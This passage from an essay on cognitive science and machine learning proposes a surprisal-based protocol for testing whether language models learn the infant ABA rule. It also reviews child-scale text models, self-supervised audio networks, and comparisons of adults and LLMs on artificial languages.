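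How many of the five conditions must hold depends on the claim. A single network that learns ABA, however it was trained, refutes the claim that neural networks cannot learn it. Showing that positive examples suffice requires a model that was never corrected, though it may have had extensive earlier training. Only the claim that a model learns *as infants do* requires all five conditions, along with an infant result for the model to match.

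### A protocol with numbers

The test could be run on a language model that has had no feedback training. The model would receive the 48 familiarization sentences from the first 1999 experiment as plain text, in random order, one per line, with no instructions. The experimenter would then add "wo fe" on a new line and record the probability the model assigns to each possible next syllable.

Surprisal is the next-token penalty in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A syllable with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its syllables. "Wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" begin with the same two syllables, so those terms cancel, and the difference in surprisal between the sentences depends only on how probable "wo" and "fe" are in third place.

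Suppose, for simplicity, that each model divides all its probability among the experiment's twelve syllables. The table gives invented probabilities for three models that have each learned something different from the ABA sentences. The last two columns show how much more surprising the ABB and ABC sentences are than "wo fe wo".

| What the model does | p("wo") | p("fe") | p("ko") | ABB minus ABA | ABC minus ABA |
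| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the first syllable | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 5.5 bits | 6.8 bits |
| Avoids immediate repeats | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 5.5 bits | 0 |
| Reuses any recent syllable | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 4.3 bits |

The first two models get the same score against ABB and differ only on the ABC control, "wo fe ko". The third passes the ABC control but fails against ABB. A model must pass both tests to succeed, as an infant would have to.

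The third model is a realistic worry. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small GPT-2 models on speech to children and gave them texts such as "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a". Naming the ball a second time made "ball" more probable in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on model size and training length. Speech to children encourages this because "ball" has about a 42% chance of recurring within three sentences.

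Two more controls take little extra work. The first repeats the experiment after ABB familiarization, as Marcus and colleagues did with their second group of infants, to catch a model that simply favours immediate repeats. The second swaps the syllables and tests "fe wo fe" against "fe wo wo", because "wo" may be more common than "fe" in the pretraining text.

The syllables should be tokens that occurred in pretraining. Cacioli also tested models on made-up words whose tokens never appeared in training. The models matched a new word to a new object, as children do, but they did so because the new tokens' vectors were similar. The effect was strongest when the text contained no familiar object to rule out, so it did not come from the reasoning children use.

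A sensible criterion, fixed in advance, would be that after ABA familiarization "wo fe wo" is at least one bit less surprising than both "wo fe fe" and "wo fe ko", which makes its last syllable at least twice as probable as either alternative. The same should hold for "de ko de" and for the swapped syllables. After ABB familiarization, "wo fe fe" should be the least surprising instead. The model should start each test from a fresh copy of the 48 sentences, because otherwise the test sentences become further examples of both patterns.

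A language model could get the 48 sentences in its prompt or be trained on them for a few extra steps. Nobody knows which is closer to what happens in a baby over two minutes, so it would be best to test both.

### When the infant result is itself null

A model that passes the test would have counted as matching the infants in 1999, but it would now be doing something that large groups of infants have not been shown to do.

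Suppose instead that the model fails, with a difference near zero on every comparison. This matches the ManyBabies 3 result, but it is almost no evidence that the model and infants share a mechanism, because an untrained network or a program that ignores its input would match that result equally well.

It is also possible that the infants learned the pattern but their looking times didn't show it. The protocol produces a surprisal, so comparing it with looking times requires an assumption about how the two are related. *The Goldilocks Effect*, a study of infants watching sequences of events, found that they kept watching longest when events were neither very predictable nor very surprising, which contradicts the simplest assumption, that infants look longer at whatever is more surprising. Its analysis would have found nothing if either its model of the infants' expectations or its assumption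 about how those expectations affect looking had been wrong.

With the first model in the table, this could produce a null result by itself. If infants look longest at about 3 bits, "wo" in third place, at 0.15 bits, is 2.85 bits too predictable, and "fe", at 5.64 bits, is 2.64 bits too surprising. Infants would look at both for about the same time even if they had learned the rule perfectly. I chose 3 bits as an illustration, and with a different optimum the same infants would show a clear preference for one or the other. Ferguson and colleagues declined to predict a direction of preference for their three- and four-month-olds, partly because it had varied so much in earlier rule-learning studies.

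A profile of what infants find easy and hard would be a better target for models than any single result. In the newborn and puppet studies, for example, adjacent repeats had an advantage over ABA. A model that reproduced this profile after experience comparable to an infant's would be much more interesting than one that scored 100% on every test. But the infant studies behind the profile are small, and after ManyBabies 3 it would be rash to build on them without replication.

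### Models trained on child-sized text

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from human-scale amounts of data, though not yet in cognitively plausible ways.

Even 10 million words is more than a seven-month-old has heard. For *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used smaller datasets, transcribed from video recordings of 20 English-speaking families with children between 6 and 36 months old. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts. The average family supplied about 142,000 tokens, which is between four days and six weeks of a child's input. All the families together supplied 2.8 million tokens, well within the range of what a child hears in seven months.

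On a test of grammatical minimal pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the GPT-2 models trained on single families averaged 55%, and the one trained on all the families reached 67%. On a test of everyday world knowledge, every model scored about 50%. Feng and colleagues kept only test items whose tokens had all appeared in the families' transcripts. That is reasonable for testing grammar, but it means the tests don't measure how a model handles new words.

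New words matter a great deal at this scale. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children and tested every model on every child's later or held-out speech. Each model predicted speech from its own child's surroundings better, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of that advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, which made up only 6% of the test. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern across children (a correlation of 0.91). A count model like this would be a good extra control for the ABA protocol. It cannot copy a new syllable, so if it passed, the materials would contain some other cue to the answer.

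Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) have probably come closest to the infant experiment with a small text model, in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. They trained BabyBERTa, a small transformer that fills in hidden words, on six-word sentences in which three nonsense words were repeated in a new order (ABC-BAC). They then tested it on pairs of sentences made from words that were not in the training sentences, one in the order ABC-BAC and the other in the order ABC-CAB. A model was right if it gave the ABC-BAC sentence a lower surprisal.

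With four passes through the data, models learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer. With ten passes, they learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but learned something from 2,000, a total of 20,000 presentations. Earlier experiments had found that 14-month-olds could learn a word-order rule from eight sentences played four times each, or 32 presentations.

The gap is very large, but the comparison is unfair because the infants had been listening to speech for 14 months, while each model began with random weights and was trained only on nonsense sentences. With no prior experience, BabyBERTa needed thousands of examples. Llama needed almost none, but it had far too much prior experience for a fair comparison.

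Friedman and colleagues also compared how learning changes as exceptions to the rule increase, which depends less on the amount of data. In an earlier study, 14-month-olds learned the rule when 5 of 16 sentences broke it, but not when 6 did. This fits the Tolerance Principle, a proposal by the linguist Charles Yang that a learner adopts a rule covering N items only if the exceptions number no more than N divided by the natural logarithm of N. For 16 sentences, the limit is 5.77. The models showed no significant drop in accuracy at that threshold and often did well with more exceptions.

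No published study appears to have given the infants' ABA test to a text model trained on a child-scale amount of language. A model given the 48 sentences in its prompt would probably fail, because, as Frank notes, in-context learning typically emerges only with vastly more data than children receive. The effect of training on those sentences is harder to predict. The model would have usable vectors for the syllables from pretraining, but Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that so few examples would have little effect unless the model had also learned something about repetition in pretraining.

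### Whether child-scale models are models of children

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed this line of research and doubt that it has revealed much about children so far. Part of their objection is that the models' training differs from a child's experience. Only about 19% of the training text for the model that won the second BabyLM competition was transcribed speech, and 10% was speech to children. Most of the models they reviewed also went through their text between three and ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The competition's organizers defended repeated passes on the grounds that people can go back to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues call this claim unsupported.

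Bazin and colleagues' second complaint is that the models still perform worse than adults. The best model scored 81% on a standard set of minimal pairs after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against roughly 90% for individual adults. Models did far worse on the rare constructions that matter most in arguments about inborn grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have neither refuted those arguments nor shown an inborn grammar to be necessary.

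They also point out that the kind of text makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They argue that if these were good models of a child, making the input more like a child's should change the scores, so children and models must differ computationally.

I find this last step the weakest. Minimal pairs may be too coarse a test to detect the difference, and the premise that speech to children matters so much is disputed. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little speech directed at them. The point about repeated passes is stronger, and it applies directly to the ABA protocol. Anyone who trains a model on the 48 sentences has to choose the number of passes, and every pass after the first gives the model exposure the infants didn't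 get.

### Models trained on sound

Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025), in *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, used wav2vec2, a network that takes in raw sound waves rather than text and learns by reconstructing short hidden stretches of them. They pretrained it on 900 hours of sound, in equal parts speech, music and environmental noise, and then froze its weights. To see whether it had detected a pattern, they hid each sound in a test sequence in turn and measured how badly the network reconstructed it.

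One study tested a neural network on four experiments originally designed for people. One was the experiment by Saffran, Aslin and Newport in which eight-month-olds picked out three-syllable words from a stream of speech. Once the words began to repeat, the network's error fell on the second and third syllables of each word but stayed high on the first, which the preceding syllables did not reliably predict.

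Another test comes closest to the ABA task because the network, like the infants in 1999, had to carry an arrangement over to new sounds without labels or correction. The network received a pattern of 16 tones three times, each time made from two new tones, so that only the arrangement repeated. Its error still fell with each repetition for most of the ten patterns, though not for the two most complicated.

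Orhan and colleagues then pretrained separate networks, each on one kind of sound. Those trained on music or environmental sounds could detect the patterns, but those trained only on speech failed all four experiments, even when the test sounds were syllables. Orhan and colleagues suggest that music and natural sounds contain far more repetition than speech. Published evidence suggests that infants, by contrast, learn rules somewhat more easily from speech than from tones. But infants also hear other sounds, and perhaps some of what they know about repetition comes from a ticking clock or a song.

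These networks have not been given the ABA test either, and giving it to them would take some work. They trained on clips of at most 20 seconds, which would hold only about eight of the 48 sentences in the two-minute familiarization. Orhan and colleagues also report that the network behaves oddly when sounds are more than 200 milliseconds apart, and all the pauses in the 1999 familiarization were longer than that.

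### Adults and language models on artificial languages

Adults are easier than infants to compare with models, because adults and models can both answer questions. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, ran three artificial-language experiments on the OpenAI models gpt-4o and o3-mini, both now several generations old.

In the first, learners were given nine made-up nouns, some with plurals in "-ka" and the rest with irregular plurals, and then had to form plurals for new nouns. The figures show how often they used "-ka".

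| Learner | 5 regular nouns, 4 irregular | 3 regular nouns, 6 irregular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children aged 5 to 7 | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% |

Whether a model matches humans in this experiment depends on whether it is compared with adults or children. Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini behaved like the adults, who roughly followed how often they had heard "-ka". GPT-4o resembled neither group, but it shared the children's sharp drop when regular nouns became a minority.

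The second experiment is more relevant to ABA because it gave learners only correct examples. They saw 24 two-phrase sentences in which each kind of marker word went with its own set of content words, then judged 96 new sentences without feedback. People made almost no word-order errors but struggled with which marker went with which words. They improved as the test went on, unlike the models. O3-mini rejected nearly everything, and in many runs its stated reason was that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. This is the list hypothesis, which the size principle favours and any learner of ABA has to avoid.

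GPT-4o never accepted a bad sentence but rejected about 40% of the good ones. Half the sentences were good, so it was wrong about a fifth of the time, slightly less often than the people. Comparing only the overall error rates would have suggested that the model matched the people.

Both models behaved like people in the third experiment, where they judged strings from two grammars and were told after each answer whether it was right. They improved over the session and did better on the grammar that people also found easier. They practiced on 120 strings, compared with 480 for the human participants.

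Some of the failures may come from prompting the models for answers, which is what Ma and Xu scored. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that a model's answers to questions about sentences can differ from the probabilities it assigns to those sentences, and that the probabilities are a better measure of its competence. O3-mini might have called a new grammatical sentence incorrect while giving it a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner. A surprisal test on the same 96 sentences would show whether this happened, without requiring any instructions.
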